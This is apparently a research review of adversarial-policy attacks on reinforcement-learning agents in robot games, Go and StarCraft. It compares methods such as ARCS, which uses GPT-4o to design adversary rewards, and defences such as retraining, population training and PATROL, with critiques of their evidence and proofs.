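*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* describes ARCS, a method that uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to replace the single reward for winning with a more detailed one. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and of the numbers in the observation, and writes four candidate rewards as code. An adversary trains briefly with each. GPT-4o then compares the win rates and the parts of each reward, and picks the best candidate as the starting point for the next round. The process takes four rounds and 32 calls to GPT-4o.

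The final reward for You Shall Not Pass gives 15 points for a win and −6 for a loss, small penalties for effort, and a payment at each timestep based on

$$12\,\big(0.995\,\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t)\big), \qquad \varphi = w\,\varphi_{\text{stand}} + (1-w)\,\varphi_{\text{block}}.$$

The score $\varphi_{\text{stand}}$ is higher when the blocker's torso is high and moving slowly, and $\varphi_{\text{block}}$ depends on the positions of the blocker and runner. The weight $w$ starts at 0.7 and falls to 0.3 as the win rate rises to 57%, so the adversary first learns to stand and then to block. Each reward reflects a change in $\varphi$, so standing up and lying down again yields roughly no net reward.

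*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* presents these rewards as tailored to the victim's weaknesses, but the reward above describes ordinary good blocking. The final reward for Kick and Defend even penalises the goalie for falling over. The instructions given to GPT-4o suggested testing how strongly the victim reacts to small changes in what it observes, but none of the final rewards for the three robot games does this. The tailoring can therefore only come from choosing the candidate rewards that work best against this victim.

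ARCS then looks for critical moments, when a mistake would hurt the victim most. It trains a second policy that can replace the victim's action with a random one, and rewards that policy for making the victim fail by changing 20 to 40 actions. In Kick and Defend, the kicker failed in 48% of episodes without interference, 51% when random actions were inserted at random moments, and 83% when this policy chose the moments.

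The adversary can't change the victim's actions in a real match, so ARCS uses these critical moments to guide further training. At these moments, the adversary earns an extra reward for provoking large changes in the victim's actions, much like the reward in Wu and colleagues' attack. The table shows the adversary's win rates in percent.

| Game | Plain PPO | Guo and colleagues' attack | GPT-4o's reward | With critical moments |
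|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37 | 51 | 60 | 65 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51 | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Kick and Defend | 68 | 80 | 87 | 91 |

Most of the improvement over plain PPO comes from the new reward. Training on critical moments adds 4 or 5 points, or 5 to 8 when applied to the two older attacks. Some of this gain may come from the extra training itself, since the paper doesn't describe a comparison with an adversary trained for the same extra time without the critical moments.

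ARCS also needs more access than its stated threat model allows. The attacker is not supposed to be able to change the victim's actions, but the search for critical moments requires it. In practice, the attacker would need a private copy of the victim.

### Comparing the methods

The last column gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, except for football.

| Method | Access beyond playing and seeing who wins | Games | Victims | Training timesteps | Gain over plain PPO |
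|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim-aware curiosity (Gong and colleagues) | Victim's rewards | Five robot games, StarCraft II | One per game | 20 million; 1.5 million in StarCraft II | Not tested; +10 in You Shall Not Pass and +8 in Kick and Defend over Guo and colleagues' attack |
| Policy coverage (Zheng and colleagues) | None | You Shall Not Pass, Kick and Defend | One per game | Not stated in the text | +24, +10 |
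| Enhanced imitator (Bui and colleagues) | Victim's observations, actions and rewards | Four robot games | One per game | 35 million | You Shall Not Pass +11, Kick and Defend +41, Sumo Humans +50, Sumo Ants −7 |
| White-box access (Casper and colleagues) | Victim's action probabilities, value estimates or activations | Football | 20 | 50 million | Same score with a tenth of the training |
| ARCS (*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*) | Victim's observations and actions, and a copy whose actions the attacker can replace | Three robot games, three driving tasks | One per game | Not stated | You Shall Not Pass +34, Kick and Defend +23, Sumo Humans +28 |

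The football results can't be ranked against the others, because the game is different and Casper and colleagues measured net points per match. Even in the robot games, the gains depend heavily on how well plain PPO did in each study. In Kick and Defend, plain PPO won 47% of games in Zheng and colleagues' study, 48% in Bui and colleagues' and 68% in the ARCS tests. An attack that started from 68% could not have gained 41 points, because that would put its win rate above 100%. The studies may also have used different kickers, since OpenAI released three.

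Results for You Shall Not Pass differ between studies even though OpenAI released only one runner and one normal blocker. The blocker wins 38% of rounds in Bui and colleagues' tests and 47% in the original study. Neither agent was learning, so training seeds can't explain the difference, and chance is unlikely to explain it with 1,000 rounds in each test. That leaves some difference in the rules or software. Sumo results are also hard to compare because some studies count a fall before any contact as a tie and others count it as a loss.

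The studies also summarise training runs differently. Gong and colleagues average five runs, while Bui and colleagues and the ARCS paper give one figure per game without showing the variation between runs. The original attack used plain PPO, and the best of its five runs reached 86% in You Shall Not Pass, slightly higher than the best figure from any of these newer methods.

Gong and colleagues' attack is the only newer robot attack with results against a masked victim. For the others, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from confusing the victim and how much from playing the game better.

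## Does retraining the victim stop the attack?

A developer who discovers an adversarial policy can train the victim further against it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass. The retrained runner usually beat the adversary it had practised against, but a new adversary trained the same way won at least as often as the first one had.

### Retraining the runner

The team retrained the runner in two ways. In single training, it faced only the adversary. In dual training, it faced either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each episode. Retraining used the same algorithm as the attack and the same budget of 20 million timesteps. They searched again for better PPO settings but got similar results, so they kept the original settings.

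Both retrained runners cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. However, the runner that practised only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is common in neural networks. The runner uses the same weights against every opponent, so training against one can overwrite what worked against another. The dual-trained runner lost much less of that ability, but the normal blocker still beat it in 57% of episodes, up from 48%.

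Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the runner meets the adversary. If the adversary appears in a share $q$ of episodes, the dual-trained runner loses less often than the original when

$$0.10q + 0.57(1-q) < 0.87q + 0.48(1-q),$$

which holds for $q$ above about 10%. Masking the runner only pays off above 27%, so dual training is clearly the better defence of the two, as long as the attacker keeps using the same adversary.

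### A second attack

Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack, training one new adversary against each retrained runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They also beat the original runner, which they had never trained against. An attacker with one of these adversaries therefore wouldn't need to know whether the developer had updated the runner.

The new adversaries also trained for 20 million timesteps, so the attacker needed about as much training as the defender had used to retrain the runner. Gleave and colleagues don't report how early in training the new adversaries began to win, so it is unclear whether the retrained runner took longer to exploit.

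KataGo's developer trained the program on ring positions, which gradually made it immune to the existing ring adversary. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the adversary won games against the retrained KataGo after a further 1,154.9 GPU days of training, equivalent to more than three years on a single graphics processor. It won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo examined 100,000.

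Each percentage point of the adversary's win rate took more computation than it had against versions of KataGo without this training. The team therefore thinks that much more training of this kind could plausibly make KataGo require too much computation to exploit. The Go result can't be used to estimate the computation needed against the robots, though, because the Go team continued training an old adversary, while Gleave and colleagues trained new ones.

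### Tripping the runner

Unlike the first adversary, which never touched the runner, the new ones lie flat on the ground and trip it up.

Gleave and colleagues say adversarial policies seem hard to eliminate, since the attack worked again. But they find it encouraging that retraining appears to have protected the runner from being confused, leaving the adversary to block it physically. They suggest that repeated retraining might protect a victim against a range of adversaries.

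The optimistic reading has some support. Tripping a runner is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do than writhing on the floor out of reach, and an attack that needs contact gives the runner something to avoid. But the new adversaries don't prove that the retrained runner can no longer be confused, because PPO tends to stick with whatever works first, and tripping may have been easier to find. A runner that can see a body lying in its path also ought to be able to go around it, so losing to these blockers is still a weakness.

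The new adversaries could also trip the original runner, which counts against the more pessimistic reading that retraining fixed one weakness by creating another. The later curiosity-driven attack by Gong's team also seems to have tripped the original runner, with no retraining involved.

Retraining could still have made the runner easier to trip. The simplest way to beat the first adversary is to ignore it, as the masked runner does, winning 99% of its episodes. A runner that learned to pay less attention to its opponent's body would be harder to confuse but more likely to run into an opponent lying on the ground. It would also do worse against normal blockers, as both retrained runners did. This is only a guess, but one could test it by measuring how much the retrained runner's actions change when its opponent's pose changes.

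### How much ordinary skill does retraining cost?

Wu and colleagues also retrained victims using only games against their own adversary. The retrained victims won more than 95% of their games against it in both You Shall Not Pass and Pong. The table shows the percentage of games they won against a normal opponent, with 100 episodes per test.

| Game | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
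| You Shall Not Pass | 6 | 25 | 16.3 |
| Pong | 40 | 44 | 41.4 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that retraining makes a victim lose its ability to beat ordinary opponents. This fits the runner, which wins about half of its episodes against the normal blocker without retraining. The evidence is weaker in Pong, where both sides have the same role and an evenly matched player would win at most half of its games. If the victim and the normal opponent started out about equal, retraining lowered the victim's win rate by at most 9 percentage points.

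They suspected that the choice of retraining games caused the problem, and that adding games against normal opponents would prevent it. Guo and colleagues tested this by splitting the retraining episodes evenly between their own adversary and a normal opponent. Performance levelled off after about 10 million timesteps in the robot games and 2.2 million in StarCraft II. All numbers in the table are percentages.

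| Game | Victim avoids defeat by the adversary | Victim beats a normal opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 26 → 68 | 12 → 12 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 30 → 93 | 60 → 59 |
| Sumo Humans | 63 → 90 | 75 → 81 |
| Sumo Ants | 97 → 98 | 34 → 41 |
| StarCraft II | 2 → 89 | 46 → 83 |

The starting values in the middle column are up to 12 points higher than those in the same study's masking test, and the paper doesn't explain why. Most of the improvements are much larger than this difference.

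With this mixture, the victims kept or improved their ordinary skill. The kicker's win rate could not have fallen far, since it beat the normal goalie only 12% of the time before retraining. The runner's result seems to conflict with the 9-point loss that Gleave and colleagues found with a similar mixture, but Guo and colleagues could easily have missed a loss of that size. They tested victims against normal opponents for 100 rounds, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 5 points. They also retrained for about half as long as Gleave and colleagues did.

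The largest gain in ordinary skill came in StarCraft II, where the victim's win rate against another well-trained agent rose from 46% to 83%. This fits the earlier evidence that the StarCraft adversary won mostly by playing better, since practising against a stronger player should help against other players too.

Retraining made no real difference in Sumo Ants. The adversary gets its draws there by jumping out of the ring, so the victim isn't making a mistake that training could correct.

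Guo and colleagues also varied the share of adversarial episodes from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. In general, a larger share made victims more robust to the adversary but worse against normal opponents. In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, even 10% improved robustness. No single mixture was best for every game, so a developer would have to find the right one by trial and error. When Tseng and colleagues retrained Go programs, they used the latest adversary in 18% of games and self-play in the rest. They were willing to give up some ordinary strength because they prioritized robustness.

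### Retraining against the wrong adversary

A developer may not know which attack the victim will face. Guo and colleagues therefore retrained one set of victims against their own attack and another against the original PPO attack, then tested both sets against both attacks. The table shows the percentage of games the victims won or tied.

| Game | Retrained on new attack, faces new attack | Retrained on new attack, faces original attack | Retrained on original attack, faces new attack | Retrained on original attack, faces original attack |
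|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 68 | 66 | 35 | 73 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 93 | 94 | 86 | 91 |
| Sumo Humans | 90 | 82 | 71 | 80 |
| Sumo Ants | 98 | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| StarCraft II | 89 | 99 | 4 | 87 |

In You Shall Not Pass, retraining against either attack protects the runner against both. In StarCraft II, a victim retrained against the original attack avoids defeat in 87% of games against that kind of adversary, but in only 4% against the newer kind, compared with 2% without any retraining. A developer who tested this victim only against the original attack would have thought the problem was largely solved.

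Guo and colleagues recommend retraining against the strongest adversary available, since the resulting victim usually handles weaker ones too. The StarCraft result is extreme because the original attack was weak there, mainly due to an unsuitable reward, and the two kinds of adversary won in different ways. Still, a developer can't know in advance whether an untried attack will resemble those already tested.

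Bui and colleagues report a similar pattern. The victim they retrained against their strongest adversary, the enhanced imitator, did best against it. A victim retrained against the plain imitator also did much better than victims retrained against the two older attacks. Their retrained victims still played well against OpenAI's normal agents.

Czempin and Gleave point out a serious gap in Guo and colleagues' study, where nobody attacked the retrained victims directly. Every adversary in the table above had trained against an original victim, so the results show only whether protection carries over to other existing adversaries. An attacker can also train a new one, and the retrained runner's 93% may not hold against it. The runners retrained by Gleave and colleagues won about 90% of their episodes against the first adversary but still lost to the second attack. Wu and colleagues' retraining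 test has the same gap.

### Why alternating rounds need not settle

If one round of retraining isn't enough, a developer could repeat the process, each time training a new adversary against the latest victim and then retraining the victim against it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *PATROL* that even in a very simple game, this can fail to improve both sides to the point where no new adversary can do any damage.

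The game is matching pennies. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The victim gets 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the adversary gets the opposite. If the victim plays heads with probability $p$ and the adversary plays heads with probability $q$, the victim's average payoff is

$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

In the only equilibrium, both players play heads half the time, which gives each of them 0. A victim that favours one side even slightly is exploitable, and an adversary's best response is to play the opposite side every time.

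Suppose the victim starts with $p = 0.4$, and each side trains until it has found its best response to the other's current policy.

| Step | Victim's chance of heads | Adversary's chance of heads | Victim's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Victim retrains | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Second attack | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim retrains | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Third attack | 0 | 1 | −1 |
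| Victim retrains | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The last row is the same as the second, so the process repeats every four steps and never reaches the equilibrium. Each round of retraining completely defeats the current adversary, but every retrained victim can lose 1 point per game on average, while the original victim could lose at most 0.2. Cutting each round short wouldn't fix this, because if both sides take only small steps toward their best responses, the two probabilities circle the equilibrium without settling on it.

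A retrained victim that beats the latest adversary may lose to earlier ones, as can happen with self-play in rock-paper-scissors, and may be no stronger than the victim it replaced. Czempin and Gleave describe the related problem that retraining may only move the victim to a new local equilibrium.

The first two attacks on the runner, however, don't look like a matching-pennies cycle. In the table, the second adversary always plays tails, and it would lose to the original victim, which plays tails 60% of the time. In You Shall Not Pass, the second round of adversaries beat both the original runner and the retrained ones. They seem stronger than the first adversary, at least against these runners. Later rounds could still cycle, but the first two show no sign of it.

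In *PATROL*, Guo and colleagues also ran ten rounds of alternating retraining in four games: You Shall Not Pass, Pong, StarCraft II and a game in which each player picks a number between −2 and 2. The retraining did not settle on a fixed pair of policies in any of the games.

In the number game, one player chooses $x$ to make $x^2y^2 - xy$ as small as possible, and the other chooses $y$ to make it as large as possible. Both choose 0 at the equilibrium. But if $x$ is 0.25, the best reply is $y = -2$. The best reply to that is $x = -0.25$, which leads to $y = 2$ and then back to $x = 0.25$. If both players always choose their best reply, the value alternates between 0.75 and −0.25 forever.

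The evidence from the three larger games is harder to interpret because the experiment tracks the adversary's win rate. That rate should swing back and forth even if both sides are improving, since whichever side trained last has just learned to beat the other. The experiment also ran for only ten rounds, so we don't know what would happen after a hundred. The researchers were promoting a different defence, which trains both players toward an equilibrium, so they had an interest in finding that alternating retraining fails.

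A better way to check for progress is to play every adversary against every victim, including those from earlier rounds. If victims are improving, later ones should lose less often to both old and new adversaries. Tseng and colleagues made this comparison in Go, where they alternated between attacking and retraining for several rounds. They trained each adversary until it won most of its games against a victim searching a set number of positions, or until it reached its computing limit. The retrained programs became more resistant to attacks they had already faced, but newly trained adversaries could still beat them.

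## Can training against many opponents prevent the attack?

Retraining a runner against one adversary leaves it vulnerable to a newly trained one. Czempin and Gleave suspected that such victims had trained against too few kinds of opponent, so they trained victims against up to 80 opponents. Other researchers have tried to train victims toward an equilibrium, where no adversary could do better than it could against perfect play. Testing any of these defences properly requires training a new adversary against the finished victim.

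### Training with a population

In population training, the victim has $n$ opponents with the same network design and goal but different random starting weights. Training alternates between updating every opponent against a fixed victim and updating the victim against all of the opponents, which are then held fixed. With $n = 1$, this is essentially ordinary self-play.

Czempin and Gleave expected training against many opponents to help because an attacker learns much as those opponents did, so its policy will probably resemble one the victim has already faced. A victim with many opponents may also find it easier to learn one sound policy than a separate trick against each. Both arguments depend on the opponents being varied, but nothing in the training rewards them for being different.

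Every opponent trains for as many timesteps as the victim. If the victim trains for $T$ timesteps, the whole population uses $(n+1)T$.

In Laser Tag, Czempin and Gleave trained five victims with each population size of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents, then attacked every victim with three new adversaries. Larger populations generally delayed the attack, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew. Adversaries needed almost twice as many timesteps to start outscoring victims trained with 80 opponents as they did against self-play victims.

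Population training only delayed the attack. Adversaries that continued training, up to 50 million timesteps, eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Their average score against the undefended self-play victims fell with further training, so by the end those victims looked more robust. This is weak evidence in favour of self-play, because an attacker can save a winning policy and stop training. Robustness was also more consistent among population-trained victims than among self-play victims, which varied widely.

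### What 80 opponents cost

Each Laser Tag victim trained for 25 million timesteps, so the defender's total with 80 opponents was

$$81 \times 25 \text{ million} = 2{,}025 \text{ million}.$$

An adversary needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average against a self-play victim, and so fewer than 30 million against this one. The defender therefore used at least 67 times as much experience as the attacker. The ratio of additional timesteps is even less favourable to the defender, at over 130 to 1, because it trained for 2,000 million more timesteps than self-play requires and this added fewer than 15 million to the attacker's training.

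Czempin and Gleave consider the extra computation tolerable in many cases, because a defender often has more computing power than an attacker and may be able to limit how much anyone can play against the victim. But such a limit also helps without the extra training: the average self-play victim is already fairly safe if attackers can collect only 5 million timesteps. At 50 million, even training against 80 opponents is not enough. Training against a population makes the most difference somewhere between those two limits.

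Because luck affects how robust a self-play victim turns out to be, a developer could instead train five victims by self-play, attack each with three adversaries trained for 50 million timesteps apiece, and keep the most robust victim. At 25 million timesteps per victim, this would take $5 \times 25 + 15 \times 50 = 875$ million timesteps, less than half as many as training the population. Czempin and Gleave did not test this method, and the chosen victim might still lose to a new adversary.

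The defence worked much better in Simple Push, in the version with 50 messages. The victim played the aggressor, and Czempin and Gleave counted an attack as successful if the adversary scored more than the victim's own training opponents had. Training against two opponents was enough, and took 75 million timesteps. Adversaries needed at least 25 million timesteps to succeed, and their lead was still small after 50 million. Training against populations of 4, 8 and 16 opponents worked no better.

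Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of high-level strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows more variation. If so, the number of opponents a victim needs to train against depends on how many distinct strategies the game has, which may have little to do with the size of the observation. They also suggest that a little variety may be enough to neutralise the messages.

### Populations against better self-play

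The Laser Tag comparison gives the population 81 times as much experience as self-play. Czempin and Gleave argue that self-play usually gains nothing from more training once it has converged, but they didn't train a self-play victim for 2,025 million timesteps to check.

More self-play sometimes helps. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes an agent that learned Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by self-play. In a small three-player version of the game, a newly trained opponent earned about 1.0 per round against the agent after 10,000 training steps, and about 0.25 against the agent from later in training. Part of that improvement must come simply from the agent learning to play, since 10,000 steps is very early in training.

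Better settings can matter as much as more training. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods in five two-player games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice. These games are small enough to compute the best response exactly, so each trained policy in effect faced a perfect attacker. One method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds a population by repeatedly adding a best response to a mixture of the earlier policies. In more than 7,000 training runs, neither PSRO nor the other specialised methods outperformed well-tuned PPO and its close relatives. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies tuned PPO badly, perhaps by giving it too small a bonus for keeping its actions random.

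Training with populations of agents looked somewhat better in the video game Street Fighter, where agents choose their moves from images of the screen. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test platform. Ding reports tests in which a new PPO opponent trained against a frozen policy until the opponent stopped improving. Against policies trained with independent PPO, where each side runs PPO on its own, the new opponent succeeded in 96% of games on one side and 91% on the other. PSRO and league training, which uses a large population of agents with different goals, helped make policies more robust. Ding still concludes that, with existing methods, it is hard to produce agents that a new opponent can't exploit.

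### Why an equilibrium would be safe

PATROL, the defence that Guo and colleagues proposed in 2023, aims for an equilibrium from the start. Let $V(\pi, \alpha)$ be the victim's expected return when it plays $\pi$ and its opponent plays $\alpha$. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium $(\pi^*, \alpha^*)$ satisfies

$$V(\pi, \alpha^*) \le V(\pi^*, \alpha^*) \le V(\pi^*, \alpha)$$

for every $\pi$ and $\alpha$. The right-hand inequality is the victim's guarantee, since no attacker can push its expected return below $V(\pi^*, \alpha^*)$. The left-hand inequality shows that no other victim policy could promise more.

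The guaranteed win rate may still be low. When PATROL's two policies for You Shall Not Pass played each other, one side won only 24% of games. If that pair were an exact equilibrium, the weaker side would be guaranteed only a 24% win rate.

PATROL searches for an equilibrium with $K$ pairs of policies, each pair containing one policy for each side of the game. It repeats three steps:

1. For each policy, find the rival in the current population against which it does worst.
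2. Train the policy against that rival with PPO for a fixed number of updates.
3. Update a network that estimates how well the policies do against each other.

At the end, the policies play one another and PATROL keeps the strongest for each side. Guo and colleagues used two pairs in their main experiments. Training took 41.5 hours in You Shall Not Pass and 30 hours in Sumo Humans, compared with 24 and 18 hours for self-play. PATROL therefore took about 1.7 times as long as self-play, far less time than an 80-opponent population requires.

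### PATROL under attack

Guo and colleagues trained new adversaries against PATROL's policies in the four robot games, Pong and StarCraft II. They used the original PPO attack and the attack by Wu's team that rewards changes in the victim's actions. The adversaries trained for 30 million timesteps in the robot games, 7 million in Pong and about 1 million in StarCraft II. For comparison, the researchers also attacked victims trained with three versions of self-play, including one in which the victim always trained against the strongest earlier policy.

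In five of the games, both attacks won less often against PATROL than against the most robust self-play version, with p-values of 0.04 or lower. Sumo Ants showed no clear difference, which is expected because the attack hardly works in that game. In videos of the robot games, adversaries trained against PATROL no longer behaved strangely, which suggests that they had found no obvious way to confuse the victim.

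The benefit was smaller in the one test against the value-difference attack. Guo and colleagues made You Shall Not Pass non-zero-sum by adding intermediate rewards, then attacked each side in turn. On one side, the adversary won 71% of games against agents trained with PATROL and 77% against agents trained with self-play. On the other side, it won 23% and 29%, respectively.

PATROL also did well against ordinary opponents. In Kick and Defend, OpenAI's agents won 12% and 30% of games against PATROL's policies for the two sides, compared with 52% and 50% against policies trained by self-play. The Sumo Humans results are harder to trust because, in one table, PATROL's first policy beats its second in 49% of games and the second beats the first in 72%, which adds up to more than 100%.

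Guo and colleagues rely most on comparing each adversary with the opponent that had trained alongside the victim. The adversary did better than this training partner against self-play victims, but worse in every game against PATROL victims. They take the latter result as evidence that the victim's worst case is bounded.

But an attacker could in principle play just as the training partner does, so the best response must do at least as well as the partner. An adversary that does worse is not the best response. The result shows that PATROL resists an attack that works on self-play victims, but not that it would resist a better attack.

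The attack settings may be part of the reason. Guo and colleagues kept them the same for every victim, so that only the victim would differ. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows a risk of this approach for attacks that alter a victim's inputs. The study trained six defences and attacked each with the same 432 combinations of settings. The strongest 5% of combinations against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. Settings that Gleave's team tuned against self-play victims may therefore work poorly against PATROL.

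### What PATROL's theorem assumes

Guo and colleagues prove that PATROL converges to an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy. The theorem requires a smooth value function and a learning rate within bounds that depend on the gradients and on how far training still has to go, so it is unclear whether the rates used in the experiments met the condition.

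The proof also makes the very demanding assumption that $K$ is large enough for a policy's strongest rival in the population to be the strongest opponent that exists. In matching pennies, a victim that plays heads 40% of the time loses 0.2 points per game to an opponent that always plays heads. If its two rivals in the population play heads 50% and 60% of the time, the stronger one wins only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ points per game, which makes the victim's worst-case loss look five times smaller than it is.

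Two pairs of policies are very unlikely to include the strongest opponent in a robot game. In the proof, a policy's opponent comes from the other $K - 1$ pairs, so with $K = 2$ there is only one candidate. The algorithm also considers the policy's own partner, which makes two. Guo and colleagues compared one, two and three pairs in You Shall Not Pass. The resulting policies won 33%, 42% and 44% of games against a self-play opponent when playing one side, and 81%, 86% and 86% when playing the other. A third pair therefore adds little skill against ordinary opponents, but the comparison didn't test the policies against new adversaries.

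The rivals keep learning, so the population might produce a strong opponent that wasn't there at the start. But the rivals learn through PPO, which can settle in a local equilibrium, as self-play seems to have done.

One of the paper's own examples shows how this can happen. Guo and colleagues report that PATROL found the equilibrium in all seven of their toy games, while self-play often failed. In one game, the first player chooses $x$ to make

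$$f(x, y) = x^3 - 9x^2 - 2x^3y^2$$

as small as possible, and the second chooses $y$ to make it as large as possible. Both numbers must lie between −50 and 50. The paper gives the equilibrium as $x = 6$, $y = 0$, where $f = -108$. If the second player stays at 0, however, the first can switch to $x = -50$ and bring $f$ down to −147,500. The point is only a local equilibrium, and PATROL stopped there. An adversary that searched more widely would exploit it.

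The proof also has a gap. It derives an inequality for one small policy update, then applies a similar inequality to the whole distance between the current policy and the equilibrium. The second inequality holds if the value function is concave in the player's own policy, which rules out separate peaks where training could get stuck. Guo and colleagues intend the theorem to cover functions that are not concave, such as the one in the toy game above.

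Even if the theorem held in full, it would describe only where training ends up, without limiting how many updates that takes, so it would guarantee nothing about a policy after 30 million timesteps. The error $\varepsilon$ comes from estimating the value function, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. Guo and colleagues say that the guaranteed level varies between games and that they can't promise any particular win rate.

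### Letting the adversary learn faster

Liu and colleagues train the victim to do as well as possible in its worst case. This is a more modest goal than finding an equilibrium, in which both players are safe, because a defender needs only the victim to be safe.

In the simplest version of the method, an adversary first trains until it finds the best response to the current victim. The victim then makes one small improvement against it, and the adversary finds a new best response. Because the adversary learns faster than the victim, the victim never has time to overfit to one opponent.

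Matching pennies shows why the difference in speed helps. When each side trains all the way to its best response, a victim that starts at 40% heads jumps to 100% and can then lose 1 point per game. If the victim instead changes its probability of heads by only 2 percentage points at a time, it reaches 50% after five steps against an adversary that always plays heads. If it overshoots to 52%, the adversary switches to tails and pushes it back. The victim then stays close to 50% and never loses more than 0.04 points per game on average. Liu and colleagues got a similar result in rock-paper-scissors, where four methods that trained both sides at the same speed failed and training with a fast adversary succeeded.

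Finding a complete best response before every small step would take too much computation in a robot game. Updating both players together, with a much higher learning rate for the adversary, takes less.

Liu and colleagues prove that both versions approach the most robust victim policy. Their theorem is stated more carefully than PATROL's and gives the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy. It applies to games with finite sets of states and actions, where a policy is a table with a separate probability for each action in each state, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

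The theorem also requires that play never visits a state vastly more often than games start in it. A wrestling match starts with both robots upright, so a fallen robot is almost never a starting state. The condition probably fails in such games, so the theorem's guarantee would not apply to them.

The number of updates also grows quickly as the allowed error $\delta$ shrinks. In the proof for the version that needs less computation, the number is proportional to $1/\delta^{10}$, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as many updates. The guarantee applies to the average over all the policies produced during training, not to the final policy, although Liu and colleagues say that known techniques could extend it to that policy.

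### Liu and colleagues' experiments

In Kuhn poker, Liu and colleagues could compute the victim's exploitability exactly. Training against a full best response gave the lowest exploitability and the fastest progress. Letting the adversary learn faster than the victim, which needs less compute, came close when the adversary's learning rate was high enough. It also worked better than training both at the same rate.

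They next trained victims in RoboSumo for 30 million timesteps each, then trained a new PPO adversary against each one for 20 million. Their victims were more robust than those trained by self-play, equal-speed training or fictitious play, which trains against an average of past opponents. The table shows the attacker's score when it controls the opponent's actions 30%, 70% or 100% of the time.

| Victim trained for | 30% control | 70% control | Full control |
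|---|---|---|---|
| 30% control | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 70% control | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Full control | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

A victim trained for full control holds an attacker with full control to 0.50. If the two sides of the ring are equivalent, that is an even match, and an equilibrium policy could do no better. Training for full control also hurts the victim's performance only slightly when the attacker has less control, whereas a victim trained for 30% control does badly against a fully controlled opponent. A defender who doesn't know how much control the attacker will have should therefore train for full control.

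This is the best result any of these defences achieved in a robot game, and 30 million timesteps is a modest amount of training. But the new adversary had less training than the victim, and it used the same basic algorithm as the adversary the victim had trained against.

### Tests from 2025

Lauffer and colleagues also used their rational adversaries to train victims in the coin game where players can't see each other. Ordinary adversarial training had taught the victim nothing in this game, because its adversary sabotaged play. The table shows how four other victims scored against two attacks. The first minimises the victim's score. The second is the variant that rewards the adversary for the gap between the victim's score and that of a more compatible partner.

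| Victim's training | Score in training | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Two deliberately different policies | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against the first kind of adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against the second kind of adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Training against the second kind of adversary raised the victim's worst result from 0.16 to 0.84 and only slightly reduced its ordinary performance. Training two policies to be as different as possible hardly helped, so variety alone was not enough in this game.

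*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which presents an attack that works through neutral agents in settings with several parties, also reports an independent test of PATROL. PATROL defended well in a zero-sum game with one victim and one adversary, provided the defender knew about the attack in advance. Its robustness collapsed when the number of adversaries changed and the attackers retrained. PATROL was designed for two players, so this finding limits where it applies but doesn't contradict the original results.

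### How hard did the attackers try?

The table compares the tests in zero-sum games that are too large for an exact best response.

| Defence and game | Defender's training | New adversary's training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 opponents, Laser Tag | 2,025 million timesteps | 50 million | Adversary wins on average, but needs almost twice as long |
| 2 opponents, Simple Push | 75 million timesteps | 50 million | Adversary gains a small lead |
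| PATROL, robot games | About 1.7 times as long as self-play | 30 million | Adversary does worse than the victim's training partner |
| Fast adversary, RoboSumo | 30 million timesteps | 20 million | Even match |

Czempin and Gleave gave their attackers twice as much training as the victim, the highest ratio of the three studies, and only their attackers eventually beat the defence. The other two defences might have done worse if their attackers had trained for longer.

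All of these adversaries trained against the finished victim, so they could adapt to its behaviour, but none used knowledge of how the defence worked. An attacker who knew that a victim had practised with 80 PPO opponents could reward the adversary for behaving unlike any of them, for example with the exploration bonuses that Gong's and Zheng's teams developed. Against PATROL, an attacker could start from a copy of the victim's training partner and try to improve it. Czempin and Gleave acknowledge that a different attack might beat their population-trained victims.

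Researchers have tested this kind of defence much harder in Go. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against versions of KataGo that had practised on ring positions. One adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move.

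## Does the threat extend to vehicles, robots and crowded settings?

Outside games, the other agent may be a pedestrian, a driver or a bystander. Researchers have attacked robots and driving policies in simulators ranging from simple grids to detailed models of a car, but tests on hardware are rare. Blame is also harder to assign without rules for who loses, since a determined driver can hit almost any car.

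### A bystander who freezes a robot

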